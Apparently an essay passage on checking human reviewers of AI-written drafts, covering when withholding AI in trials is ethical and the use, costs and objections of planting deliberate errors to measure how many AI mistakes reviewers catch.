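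Withholding an AI system is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps, since people in the group without it receive the usual service. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real medical consultations, in which one group had no chatbot. Software that tried to identify the group from the doctors' notes did little better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text, though it doesn't show that the notes were correct.

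Withholding an AI system becomes unethical when good evidence shows that it prevents serious harm that people working alone would not. A hospital shouldn't switch off software that finds bleeding on head scans just to see how many cases its doctors miss. It can use old scans instead, or record the doctor's answer before showing her the software's, so that the patient still benefits from both. Withholding an interview summary is less dangerous because officials must read all the evidence anyway, but the extra reading may delay somebody's decision.

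### Objections to planted errors

Reviewers may find planted errors more easily than real ones, which the team can test by comparing the two detection rates. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, as measured by careful audits, the planted errors are too easy. The detection rate for planted errors can still reveal a change over time if those errors stay equally difficult. When a new model starts to make different mistakes, the team should replace the planted errors, using the old and new sets side by side for a few months so that it can link the two series of results.

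Reviewers who know about the tests may check more carefully. If they do so on every draft, fewer real errors get through, which is good for applicants, but the score may not hold once the tests stop. It is worse if they recognise the altered drafts or warn each other about them. Each planted error should therefore appear in only one reviewer's queue. The team can also compare reading times, because reviewers who spend much longer on altered drafts than on similar ones may have guessed that they are being tested, even when they miss the error.

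Planted errors also make errors more common, as do the old wrong cases added to an auditor's batch. Twenty planted errors a month would raise the share of wrong drafts from 5% to only about 6%, but would double the share if it started at 1%. Airports run the test partly to produce this increase.

Some evidence suggests that a less reliable AI system keeps people engaged. D3 at Harvard describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Those using an AI system that was about 75% accurate outperformed those using one that was about 85% accurate. But the recruiters knew in advance how good their system was, so the result may reflect what they had been told rather than the errors they encountered. Whether or not planted errors keep reviewers engaged, they should carry a hidden tag so that the team can exclude them from the AI error rate and the override rate.

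Staff may resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or drive them to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They compare drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send to their employees. The team can announce the tests without saying when they will happen, explain each missed error privately, and watch whether reviewers begin to reject more correct drafts. Because individual scores are imprecise, a manager shouldn't discipline anyone over a single set of 20.

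The most serious objection is that a planted error might hurt someone. If reviewers miss 6 of the 20 planted errors each month and the software fails to hold back one in a hundred of those missed, a planted error will reach a decision-maker less than once a year. At the rates above, about 30 ordinary AI errors would get through each month. That comparison won't satisfy an applicant who loses her case because of an error the office planted, so a second person should confirm each month that every planted error has been removed.

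Some work is never safe to test live. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. The summary team can do something similar by planting errors in closed cases. Twenty tests at about 47 minutes each would take roughly 16 hours of reviewing that helps no current applicant, and reviewers might notice that the cases are old.
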